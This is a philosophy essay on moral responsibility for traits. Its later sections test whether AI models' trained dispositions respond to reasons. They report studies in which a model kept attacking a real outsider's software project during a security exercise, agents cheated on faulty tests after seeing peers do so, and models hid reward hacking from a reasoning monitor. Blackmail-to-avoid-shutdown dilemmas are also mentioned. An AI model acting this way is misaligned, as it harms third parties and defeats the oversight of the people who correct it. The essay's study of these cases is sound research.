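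Matthew Talbert accepts a conclusion of this kind in "Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame" (2009), arguing that how people acquired their values is largely irrelevant to whether they are blameworthy. If a woman with implanted values knowingly hurts someone because she thinks his suffering does not count, her action expresses contempt for him, and he has as much reason to resent it as if she had grown up with those values. She is guilty even though the surgeon who implanted them is guilty too. Talbert's view explains why the victim's resentment makes sense, but it is hard to accept if she acts on the first morning after the implantation. The night before, she was peaceful and would have been horrified by what she was about to do, and she had no chance to prevent it.

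How recently the surgery happened may explain much of this reluctance. Twenty years later, Mary would have defended her new values in many arguments, raised her children by them and lost friends over them. By then, most people would regard the values as hers, even if she had never heard of the operation. Fischer and Ravizza can agree, as long as their account doesn't require her to discover the surgery before she can take responsibility. If it does, they need to explain why someone with an ordinary upbringing doesn't have to discover how her parents shaped her values.

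Fischer draws a similar line between early and late manipulation. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Derk Pereboom discusses two cases involving a man called Plum. In the first, others manipulate Plum directly when he acts. In the second, they only design him at the beginning of his life. Fischer holds that Plum can be responsible in the second case but not in the first, where he does not own his mechanism. Inheriting a trait is like the second case, except that there are no designers. On this view, a woman can own a temper she was born with, because she grew up learning to answer for what she did in anger.

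### Answering for a judgement

Attributionists think that responsibility for a trait doesn't depend on where it came from or whether the person can control it. Robert Adams defended an early version of this view in "Involuntary Sins" (1985). He describes a young man who comes out of the Hitler Youth with vile beliefs. The organisation surrounded him with propaganda, and he may have had little chance to believe anything else. Adams thinks we can still reproach him for his beliefs, because they are part of who he is morally, however he came by them. T. M. Scanlon later tied responsibility to attitudes that are sensitive to a person's judgement about reasons. Unlike hunger, fear is usually such an attitude, since it tends to fade when someone concludes that she is in no danger.

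Angela Smith (2008) holds in *Control, responsibility, and moral assessment* that a person is responsible for whatever reflects her judgement in a way that makes it appropriate, in principle, to ask her to defend it. This covers most beliefs, desires and emotions, and even what she notices and forgets, but not her height or hearing. Smith was mortified when she failed a hearing test at school, but nobody could sensibly have asked her to justify the result. Someone who calls her selfish, by contrast, is challenging her to explain herself or admit fault.

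Smith's best-known example is forgetting a close friend's birthday. She did not decide to forget it or mean to hurt anyone, but she rang her friend to apologise, and neither of them doubted that she was responsible. We expect people to remember what matters to them, so forgetting can show that something matters too little. In another example, from George Eliot, Captain Wybrow offers jelly to Miss Assher, who asks sharply whether he has not learned by now that she never takes it. He did not choose to overlook this, but his failure to notice suggests that he cares too little about her.

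Fischer and Tognazzini agree that neither Smith nor Wybrow chose to forget or overlook anything, but they trace each failure to an earlier omission. Smith could have put the birthday in her calendar or set up an email reminder, and she is responsible for forgetting because she freely did neither. If she had taken every reasonable precaution and still forgotten, they think her friend couldn't hold her responsible. Similarly, Wybrow probably passed up many chances to ask Miss Assher about herself. They say we can't properly blame him if nothing he should have done would have made him more attentive.

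Smith rejects a similar suggestion by Neil Levy. Her friend expected her to remember the birthday, not merely to take steps that made remembering more likely. And she might have forgotten to take those steps, and then we would have to look for still earlier steps that she should have taken to remember them. Fischer and Tognazzini can stop this regress at any omission she had control over, such as seeing the calendar and deciding not to bother. But people often forget birthdays without ever having had such a moment.

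The case of the woman who forgets despite taking every precaution does not decide between the two theories. She set three reminders, so she plainly cares about her friend, and Smith can also say that her forgetting reflects no bad judgement. A better test is a version of Wybrow whose parents taught him from infancy that women's wishes are trivial, and who never had a real opportunity to learn otherwise. Fischer and Tognazzini would excuse him, because they think his judgement isn't properly his own unless we can trace it to something he freely did or omitted. Smith would hold him responsible. Miss Assher complains that he thinks her wishes don't matter, and it would be strange to tell her that he doesn't really think this.

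Smith takes the same view of Robert Harris, a murderer who suffered horrific abuse as a child. After shooting two young men, he reportedly suggested it would be amusing to dress up as police officers and tell the parents. Smith grants that his childhood may soften our criticism, because it was harder for him than for most people to appreciate the value of other people's lives. But she thinks he was fully responsible for the judgements behind what he did, and that denying this treats him as someone to manage instead of someone to reason with.

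Smith allows some exceptions. A hypnotist might make a man think "Jones is evil" whenever the phone rings, though Jones is his best friend and the thought baffles him. The man need not answer for the thought, because it does not reflect his own assessment of Jones. This exception does not obviously extend to Mary, who can defend her new view of abortion and would be offended if someone called it a symptom. Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that Smith's theory can handle every case of manipulation, and Mary's seems to be a hard case for it.

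Portmore tries to keep what is attractive in attributionism while holding that accountability requires control. He argues that responding to reasons is itself a kind of control, even over attitudes that nobody can change at will. He considers Chen, a well-educated woman who believes, as her parents taught her, that the earth is a few thousand years old. She knows the scientific evidence and can respond to it, so she seems accountable for keeping the belief. Portmore stipulates that she could have made herself give it up only by reading a book of dangerous conspiracy theories, which she had promised her mother not to read, so we cannot blame her for not reading it. Even where tracing works, he thinks, it identifies the wrong fault, since Chen's fault was disregarding the evidence.

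### Levy on vicious people

Neil Levy (2002), in *Are We Responsible for Our Characters?*, argues that the worse people's characters are, the less responsible they are for them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have at most indirect control over their characters. Someone who always suspects other people's motives cannot simply decide to be more generous, but she can seek out generous friends and read about cases of real altruism.
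2. Being able to do something is not enough for responsibility. A bystander who could have saved a dying man by resuscitating him is not responsible for his death if nobody in her society has heard of resuscitation.
3. So a person is responsible for her character only if she knows that she can change it and how it ought to change, or is to blame for not knowing.
4. A truly vicious person sees the world through her vices, so she does not know that she ought to change.
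5. She is not to blame for this ignorance, because it does not come from any earlier act that she knew to be wrong.
6. So she is not responsible for her vicious character.

Levy compares character to a pair of glasses that people look through and cannot take off. A person might discover a distortion because someone she trusts points it out, or because other people keep behaving better than she predicted. A moderately suspicious woman can learn in both ways, but a thoroughly suspicious one has few decent friends, thinks those she has are naive, and wonders what a stranger is after when he returns her purse. Telling her to examine herself may make things worse, since she will compare herself with the people she admires, just as a racist who conscientiously examines his character may only become a more consistent racist.

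The argument seems sound for someone whose vices affect everything, but there may be very few such people. Most people are like the man who belittles his colleague but is patient with his daughter, and who could notice the difference. Levy accepts that people with mixed characters may be to blame for their faults. He also says that control can make people responsible for their actions even if not for their characters. A thoroughly suspicious employer may be unable to see why she should trust anyone, but she can still know that the law forbids her to read her employees' letters.

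In a later article, Smith rejects Levy's way of separating bad people from blameworthy ones because it treats bad people as passive victims of their own judgements, as she was of her poor hearing. This is a poor description of most cruel people, who have opinions about their victims and act on those opinions. But Smith's objection does not answer the fourth step of Levy's argument, because a woman can actively judge other people and still have no way of discovering that she judges them badly.

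### Strawson's regress

Levy adds that children form much of their characters before they can appreciate moral reasons, so that even good people are not responsible for the basic shape of theirs. Galen Strawson's regress argument, in "The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility" (1994), generalises this point to everyone and to every age:

1. People do what they do, in the circumstances, because of what they are like.
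2. So to be truly responsible for what they do, they must be truly responsible for what they are like, at least in the mental respects that matter.
3. To be truly responsible for that, they must have chosen to be like that, and they must have chosen on the basis of some values or preferences.
4. They must then be truly responsible for those values, so they must have chosen them too, on the basis of earlier ones.
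5. Nobody can complete an endless series of such choices, so nobody is truly responsible for anything.

Strawson uses "true" responsibility to mean the kind that would make it intelligible for God to reward people with heaven and punish them with hell. The doctor who trained herself at 25 not to feel her patients' distress shows why the argument is troubling. She did it because she was ambitious and could not bear to hear people cry. If she chose to be ambitious, she did so because of something else about her, and if we keep tracing her choices back, we eventually reach a child who had not chosen any of her traits.

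Fischer and Ravizza can reject the second step. The doctor's training came from a mechanism that was her own and responded to reasons, and they do not require that she also made the mechanism, just as a driver can guide a car she did not build. The same reply applies to ownership. A child does not choose the upbringing that leads her to see herself as a fair target of blame, but she can take responsibility without being responsible for doing so. This seems reasonable for everyday blame, but it does not show that anyone deserves hell. It also leaves a good deal to luck, because another child may never have had parents who taught her to answer for what she did.

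### A trait that neither its owner nor reasons can change

Suppose the man who interrupts his colleague had parents who taught him from infancy that people like her have nothing worth hearing. He could not have rid himself of this arrogance. It affects his behavior in the same way however good her ideas are and however hurt she looks, and he doesn't realize that he ought to keep it in check. He therefore lacks control over forming, keeping and expressing it.

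On Fischer and Ravizza's account, he probably owns the mechanism, since he learned as a child to answer for what he does without thinking. But if the mechanism that moves him to interrupt is his arrogance, he is not responsible, because it does not respond to reasons and his responsibility cannot be traced back to anything earlier. A man who got the same arrogance from a surgeon last week would not be responsible either, and he would also lack ownership. Fischer and Ravizza's disagreement with Bratman makes no difference here, because it is about traits that respond to reasons at least a little. They would hold the first man responsible if the mechanism were his practical reasoning as a whole, which may respond to many reasons even though his arrogance keeps him from seeing hers. Todd and Tognazzini's added condition would still excuse him.

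Portmore's argument also does not support blaming him, because it covers only what responds to reasons. Levy would excuse him for his character if the arrogance affects everything he sees, but might not if it affects only how he sees people like her. Even then, he would not be responsible for keeping a trait he could not have lost. Strawson would excuse him too, but no more than he would excuse a man who had become arrogant on purpose.

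Smith and Talbert would hold the arrogant man in the meeting responsible, provided that his arrogance expresses a judgement about his colleague. It does, because he thinks that his colleague has nothing to say, and Talbert would blame him even if a surgeon had made him think so. Not every non-responsive trait expresses a judgement. If an illness had numbed the doctor's feelings, she might still judge that her patients matter and be upset that she felt nothing for them. Smith would then have no reason to hold her responsible for the numbness.

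A thought that no reason could ever change is less clearly a judgement. In *On fundamental responsibility*, Malmgren (2019) holds that we are responsible in the most basic way only for states that we can become aware of by reflection and that our deliberation can directly change. She imagines creatures whose beliefs become fixed as soon as they form, so that only something like surgery or drugs could remove them, and says that such states would arguably not be beliefs. If the man's contempt is fixed in this way, it is closer to the hypnotised man's thought about Jones than Smith's theory suggests, although he is not puzzled by his contempt.

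Smith could answer that the man's contempt guides his behaviour and that he would defend it if asked. That seems enough to make the contempt his, and it gives his colleague good reason to think badly of him and avoid him. But Smith describes moral criticism as a demand that someone reconsider his judgement and give it up if he cannot defend it. This demand makes sense for Chen, who can follow the evidence about the age of the earth, and for a Captain Wybrow who could still learn to notice what Miss Assher likes. It makes much less sense for a man who could not respond to any reason.

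## Whether an AI model's trained dispositions respond to reasons

Researchers can put the same AI model into the same situation dozens of times, change one fact, and count how often its behaviour changes. Nobody can rerun a meeting this way to find out whether an arrogant man would have let his colleague finish speaking if she had looked more hurt. Philosophers have to imagine such cases, and they often disagree about what would happen.

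A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, produces text using a network with billions of numbers called weights. Developers first adjust the weights until the network predicts human writing well, then adjust them further so that the model more often answers and acts as they want. This leaves the model with trained dispositions, stable tendencies such as answering politely, refusing certain requests or persisting with a difficult task. Developers usually fix the weights before releasing a model, so its dispositions stay the same from one user to the next.

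A model's trained dispositions could respond to reasons even if the model is neither conscious nor morally responsible. Receptivity and reactivity are patterns in what a system would recognise and do, so researchers can look for them without knowing whether it has any experiences. A model that showed both might still not be responsible, because Fischer and Ravizza also require that the mechanism be the agent's own.

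### What counts as a model's mechanism

The problem of deciding what counts as the mechanism arises for models too. If the mechanism is the fixed weights, we are testing something like the whole driver, including capacities that play no part on a given occasion. The weights also leave out much of what influences a model's behavior. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai 2024) applies Christian List and Philip Pettit's definition of agency to language models. On this reading, a model represents the world through its weights and its activations, the temporary values in the network as it processes a text. Its aims come partly from training and partly from the prompt, the instructions someone has just given it.

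To test whether a model's dispositions respond to reasons, we have to hold fixed its weights and the kind of context it is working in, such as a long task with tools, and vary particular facts within that context. The context is all the text that the model is working from, including its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of any tools it has used. We can't hold the whole context fixed, because new reasons can reach a model with fixed weights only through its context, and we would have no variation in reasons to test.

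Many recent models also write out reasoning before they answer or act. This text becomes part of the context and can influence what follows, so it makes sense to include it in the mechanism when it occurs. The mechanism is probably best described as the weights operating on a certain kind of task, together with any written reasoning the model normally produces for it. Like the driver's monitored habit, this description includes what was active at the time and excludes idle capacities.

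Spizzirri (2026) points out in *The Specification Trap* that what a model learns during a conversation changes its activations but not its weights, so each session starts from the same weights. This shows that trained dispositions resist change but, as with the cautious climber, it does not show that they ignore reasons when they operate.

### Answers without written reasoning

A model that answers without writing out any reasoning does something similar to a person who acts without deliberating. The network still does a great deal of calculation for each word, and a relevant change in the question can change the answer, so the answer need not be like a reflex. A version of Arpaly and Schroeder's regress argument also applies to models. A model that reasons in writing does not first write out reasons for each word of its reasoning, so if its written reasoning responds to reasons, some process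 without written reasoning must do so too.

The comparison works less well for monitoring. The driver's attention returns when she sees a barrier, but a model set to answer immediately may have no chance to reason first.

Written reasoning resembles deliberation only if it helps to produce the answer, and research suggests that it is an unreliable guide to what produces the answer. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites 2025 work by Chen and colleagues as evidence that written reasoning can omit the causes of a model's behaviour. It also describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor that read models' reasoning could detect cheating on programming tasks. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training, heavily trained models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it. In 2026, Mitrani Hadida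 and colleagues found that penalising only a model's final actions can also lead to concealment, which carries over to new tasks.

It is better to change a fact and see whether a model's behaviour changes than to rely on the model's explanation alone. The same is true of the shoppers who chose between identical stockings.

### Replaying an attack

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to retrieve protected information from a simulated computer network as a cybersecurity exercise. After its first attempts failed, the model tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI (2026) reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no real-world harm resulted.

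Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated tools and no internet access. They took a summary of the model's work from just before a key step in the attack and added clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They ran the task 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to sixteen. They also gave the model the same summaries and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

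After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even with sixteen clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers counted preparing, attempting or completing a harmful action as continuing. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

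Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, never attacked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour. Anthropic also ran its own replay from a particular point in the incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

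### Receptivity without reactivity, or two mechanisms

These results look like receptivity without reactivity. Mythos 5 can identify the reason against attacking, since it gives that reason when asked, but it attacks anyway. Fred was in a similar position when his phobia kept him from his daughter's wedding.

Mythos 5 nevertheless passes Fischer and Ravizza's test of weak reactivity if we count the explicit instruction as a sufficient reason to stop, because it usually stopped when the summary contained one. If reactivity is "all of a piece", as they claim, it could also have stopped for the maintainer's sake. The replay tests that claim about as directly as anyone can, and the result counts against it. The model stopped in 22 of 25 runs with the instruction, but in none of the 25 with sixteen clarifications about a real person. Twenty-five runs cannot prove that it would never stop for that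 reason, since a model that stopped one time in ten would still have about a 7 per cent chance of attacking in all 25. But a mechanism that so rarely responds to serious harm would fail any standard that requires a range of reactions in nearby cases.

A single run in which a model stops would be weak evidence that it stops for a reason, because the same model can behave differently in the same situation by chance. Researchers need to show that it stops more often when the reason is present.

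The other interpretation is that there are two mechanisms. A direct question draws the model's attention to the maintainer and requires only an answer, whereas the exercise gives the model a goal and a long record of failed attempts to reach it. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training, which is meant to make it act as people intend, may generalize less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. If so, its good answers show that one mechanism is receptive to reasons but are little evidence about the mechanism behind the attack.

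Some of the evidence supports this view. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of attacking runs contained any written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the Mythos 5 runs with all sixteen clarifications, the researchers asked the model about the maintainer after each turn. As the task went on, the model answered more often that the maintainer was simulated, although nothing it had found supported this. So working on the task seems to have impaired its recognition of the reason, not just its reaction to it.

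However, the weights and the information in the summary were the same in both settings. If every change of context created a new mechanism, no test could count against a model, because someone could always attribute the failure to a different mechanism. It seems better to say that Mythos 5 has a trained disposition to finish its task, and that this disposition distorts how it uses evidence, much as arrogance can distort careful reasoning.

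The model's justifications fit this explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues identified fifteen kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because his profile mentioned AI coding tools, which many real programmers use. It also argued that no responsible designer would make an exercise depend on attacking a stranger, which assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so they aren't explained by a general lack of ability. In a separate set of incidents, Anthropic found that its models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, which it calls "biased reasoning".

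This evidence comes mostly from what Mythos 5 said when questioned, though a preliminary look at its written reasoning found similar patterns. The replays were simulations, so a model that suspected this was right, even if its arguments were bad. But that does not explain why it would attack while saying, when asked, that the target was real.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 100 other simulated exercises to find out how common such attacks are. The table shows how often each model tried to attack an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason that appeared in its written reasoning.

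| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
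| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never attempted an attack, but if its written reasoning is a fair guide, this was mainly because it expected the attack to fail, so its record is poor evidence that it responds to moral reasons. The better results of the newer Anthropic models are also hard to interpret, because these models suspected that someone was testing their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. If the newer models refrain only when they suspect a test, they are like a man who stops interrupting his colleague only when his boss is listening. Conversely, GPT-6 Astra's attacks may not show what it would do to a real target, because in 89 per cent of runs it stated that the results of its tools were fabricated.

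### What other agents do

Although Mythos 5 responded too little to a good reason, a model can also respond too much to a poor one, such as the fact that others are doing the same thing. Vaid tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each a separate session with a model. Most used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests for their code was faulty and always failed correct code. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete as specified.

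In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. In a later one, agents worked in teams and could read a record of the code their teammates had submitted. The rule against cheating was the same for everyone, but 94 per cent of agents who saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

Some of this sensitivity makes sense. If an employer has accepted a colleague's shortcut, that is evidence that the employer doesn't mind. The agents also took account of evidence against cheating. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, without acceptance labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater. Only 12 did so when an honest agent had posted a warning, and 2 when there were two warnings.

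But the agents gave the rule itself surprisingly little weight. An AI reviewer judged a teammate's cheat and almost always rejected it, yet 59 of 172 agents then cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that the record shows agents how to cheat as well as seeming to permit it, since it contains code that passes the faulty test. To the extent that agents copy the code because it is there, they are not responding to a reason. A note saying that the record was for information only also made little difference. Among agents using an older model, gpt-4.1, 80 per cent cheated with the note and 86 per cent without it.

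Agents often wrote that they copied the cheat because it had been accepted, but Vaid rightly treats the experiments that changed the label as stronger evidence than this written reasoning. Vaid also used a probe to measure a pattern in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. On a scale where 0 is an agent working alone and 1 is an agent told it could cheat, agents scored 0.49 after seeing a cheat labeled as accepted and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without a label. This difference fits the idea that the label works partly as permission, but the margins of error overlap.

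Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That is the right behaviour, but it doesn't by itself show that the model responds to reasons, because a model blindly following a rule to report faulty tests would do the same. To tell the difference, one would have to give the model a good reason not to report the test, such as permission from the person who set the task, and see whether it still did.

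These experiments also show why the weights alone are a poor choice of mechanism. The same weights produced agents that almost never cheated and agents that almost always did, depending on what they had read. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent. The tendency seems to have depended mainly on the context, so it was more like a temporary state than a lasting trait.

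Something similar may happen outside experiments. Redwood Research quotes the written reasoning of an agent in a real incident. The agent noted that an action was outside its task, then concluded that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the agents would probably not have found one another's messages unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Their peers may therefore have given them a justification for what they were already doing.

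### Whether responsiveness amounts to guidance control

Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, argues that the right pattern of behaviour, even without consciousness, is enough for the kind of free will compatible with determinism. Porter gave language models moral dilemmas, then added details such as a personal relationship or social pressure and asked them to reconsider. The hypothesis would have failed if the models' answers had stayed the same. Porter concludes that models can weigh reasons and correct inconsistencies, and so have free will to some degree.

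Defining responsiveness by what a system does is reasonable, since Fischer and Ravizza's own conditions concern recognition and action. But a good test has to specify which changes of answer the reasons support, because a model that gives in to social pressure changes its answer too, as Vaid's agents changed their behaviour when they saw a teammate cheat. Dilemmas also test only what a model says it would do, and Mythos 5 often gave the right answer about an attack that it then continued. Porter's requirements include psychological discomfort at one's own inconsistency. Answers to dilemmas can't show that a model feels this, and the requirement fits badly with the claim that consciousness is unnecessary.

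Developers often train a model to score highly on a fixed measure of what people prefer. Spizzirri thinks this produces only an imitation of guidance control, because the model becomes sensitive to whatever raises the score, not to the moral reasons that the score is supposed to represent. A calculator and a table of memorised sums may both give 2 for 1 + 1, but only the calculator adds. Similarly, a model that responds to moral reasons and one that responds to scores may behave alike in training but differently elsewhere. According to Spizzirri, real responsiveness would require a continuing connection to human moral discussion, through which a model could revise its values.

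The replay study gives this view some support. Mythos 5 gave good answers to direct questions but behaved badly in a long task, and Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that its training rewarded reasoning that let it finish tasks, whether or not the reasoning was sound. They stress that their evidence is indirect. But a released model does not normally consult a score when it acts. The score helped to shape its weights, much as praise helps to shape a child's character, and someone who learned to be kind because her parents praised her can still respond to other people's needs. Whether a model responds to reasons depends on how it behaves when they favour something other than the rewarded behaviour. Spizzirri concedes that the theory does not yet offer a way to tell real responsiveness from a sophisticated imitation. The theory therefore gives us grounds for suspicion but does not show that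 every trained model is unresponsive to reasons.

Dai doubts that models have the control that responsibility requires. List and Pettit hold that a responsible agent must face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge the options, and have the control to choose between them. Dai allows that a language model might meet the first two conditions. But a model may represent one action as better than another without being able to act on that judgement, and Dai thinks this is a serious problem in the case of many harms models might cause.

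Dai's distinction between judgement and control describes Mythos 5 well, but it leaves open what kind of control was missing. The model could have left the maintainer alone, and usually did when told to. It seems to have lacked a reliable link between judging that an attack would harm someone and holding back for that reason. This is a failure of reactivity, and the differences between models suggest it may not affect all of them equally. Dai concludes that we should see AI as the outcome of political processes, in which people with conflicting aims decide what to build. We could accept that even if some models had guidance control, because developers would still have to answer for the dispositions they had trained into those models.

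## Who controls a disposition that training produced

A clinic uses an AI model to book appointments. Training has left the model with a strong tendency to finish whatever task it receives. One morning there is no free slot for a patient with a sore throat, so the model cancels a stranger's heart check-up and gives him hers. Suppose that it would have done this however badly she needed the check-up, so the tendency is non-responsive. As with the doctor on the cancer ward, someone may still have had control over forming the tendency, keeping it or expressing it. But the doctor was one person throughout, whereas several parties shape what a model does:

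- Formation: the developer chooses the training data and the objectives, meaning the behaviour that training rewards.
- Retention: the developer decides whether to release the model, monitor it, retrain it or withdraw it. The deployer, in this case the clinic, decides whether to go on using it.
- Expression: the clinic decides what the model may do, what instructions it works under and when it must ask a member of staff. The developer also sets some limits for all its customers.

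The clinic had guidance control over giving the model permission to cancel appointments, because its manager would have refused if she had thought patients might lose urgent ones. The developer's staff had similar control over their choice of training data. But someone can control how a model is trained without controlling which tendencies it acquires. As with Jeff, responsibility for the result then depends on what people could foresee. The model could have had control over expressing its tendency, but it lacked even that, because no fact about the stranger would have stopped it.

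### Meaningful human control

Similar questions arose earlier about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). The principle was that people, rather than computers, should control decisions to use lethal force and so remain responsible for them. It was popular, but nobody had worked out exactly what it required.

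Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, built an answer from Fischer and Ravizza's theory. They thought that it was not enough to have a person involved, since someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on controls very little. They treated the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and proposed two necessary conditions:

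- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts were different, its behaviour would change accordingly.
- Tracing: at least one person who helps to design or use the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may fairly hold her responsible for those effects.

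The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well, but only because most of the wolves were standing in snow. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf, so it was tracking the snow rather than the animal.

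Fischer and Ravizza's conditions for guidance control concern a single agent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven spread these conditions over several people and a machine. The reasons the system tracks may be a legislator's or a designer's rather than the operator's, and the person who understands the system may be someone else. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control even if no single person has guidance control over what it does.

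The new theory also changes which reasons matter, and it makes meaningful human control compatible with terrible behaviour. Fischer and Ravizza require that an agent recognise some moral reasons. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers, because an unlawful attack suits her plans, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think the weapon is under meaningful human control, since it responds to her reasons, bad as they are, and she can answer for the attack.

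The third change concerns ownership. Fischer and Ravizza let a person own a habit without knowing how it works, and they treat tracing separately. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn ownership into a kind of tracing, which requires somebody to understand the system. This makes sense for machines, because nobody gradually takes responsibility for a booking model while growing up, as people do for their own habits. But it requires more knowledge than guidance control does, which is a problem if nobody understands what training will produce.

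### How a responsibility gap arises

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines a responsibility gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how one could arise without anyone meaning harm. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that military commanders will take responsibility for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. As a result, nobody meets the tracing condition, which requires the same person to understand the weapon and accept responsibility for its use.

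The clinic could be in the same position. The developer's engineers may know that their model tends to finish tasks even when this harms other people, but expect customers to restrict it. The manager may accept responsibility for the bookings but believe that the model would never cancel an urgent one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want operators to check a system before relying on it, as a pilot should check the cockpit, and designers to make such checks possible. A warning from the engineers could have let the manager meet the whole condition, but they can give one only if they know about the tendency themselves.

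### Narrow training with broad effects

Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, treat compassion in an AI system as a standing disposition, a matter of what the system would do across many different circumstances. They also hold that designers can foresee some effects of their technology and so bear some responsibility for them. How much a language model's designers can foresee depends largely on how its training generalises.

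In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning models (training them further) on a narrow set of insecure code examples made them behave badly in areas unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment in which Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. Most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. The models seem to have learned from what the examples implied about their author's intentions, as well as from the code itself.

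Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of explanation: training strengthens a bad "persona", or character, that the model already contained; the model learns the intention implied by the data; or the effect comes from the training process itself. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* offers strong evidence that a persona is involved. Before any fine-tuning, the researchers found a pattern in a model's activations that corresponded to such a persona. When they removed this pattern from the activations throughout fine-tuning, broad misalignment fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding more of it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced more misalignment, up to 45.4 per cent.

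Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible. The broad misbehaviour appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so developers could often avoid it by stopping training earlier. In a second set of experiments, which used medical data, stopping early prevented a spread to general untruthfulness in 67 per cent of cases. The exact rates in all this work call for some caution, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that they shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

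Before 2025, a developer who trained a model on insecure code was in a similar position to McKenna's football player, since it could foresee little beyond the model writing insecure code. A developer who does this today is more like Jeff, because it can be expected to know that bad behaviour may spread, though it may not know which questions will bring that behaviour out.

Developers may also be able to foresee the effects of training more precisely. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' activations on test questions before narrow fine-tuning, and found that these activations could predict how well aligned the models' answers would be afterwards. If such predictions become reliable, a developer who doesn't make them will find it harder to plead ignorance. For now, they are mostly a reason to test more carefully, especially when the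 possible harm is serious.

### Teaching reasons

Developers also need to know whether good behavior learned in training will carry over to situations the training didn't cover. At Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models had behaved badly. One dilemma tests whether a model will blackmail a man after reading in a company's emails that he is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Others give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

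Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 further in different ways and measured how often it misbehaved across the three kinds of dilemma. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
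| More dilemmas of this second kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

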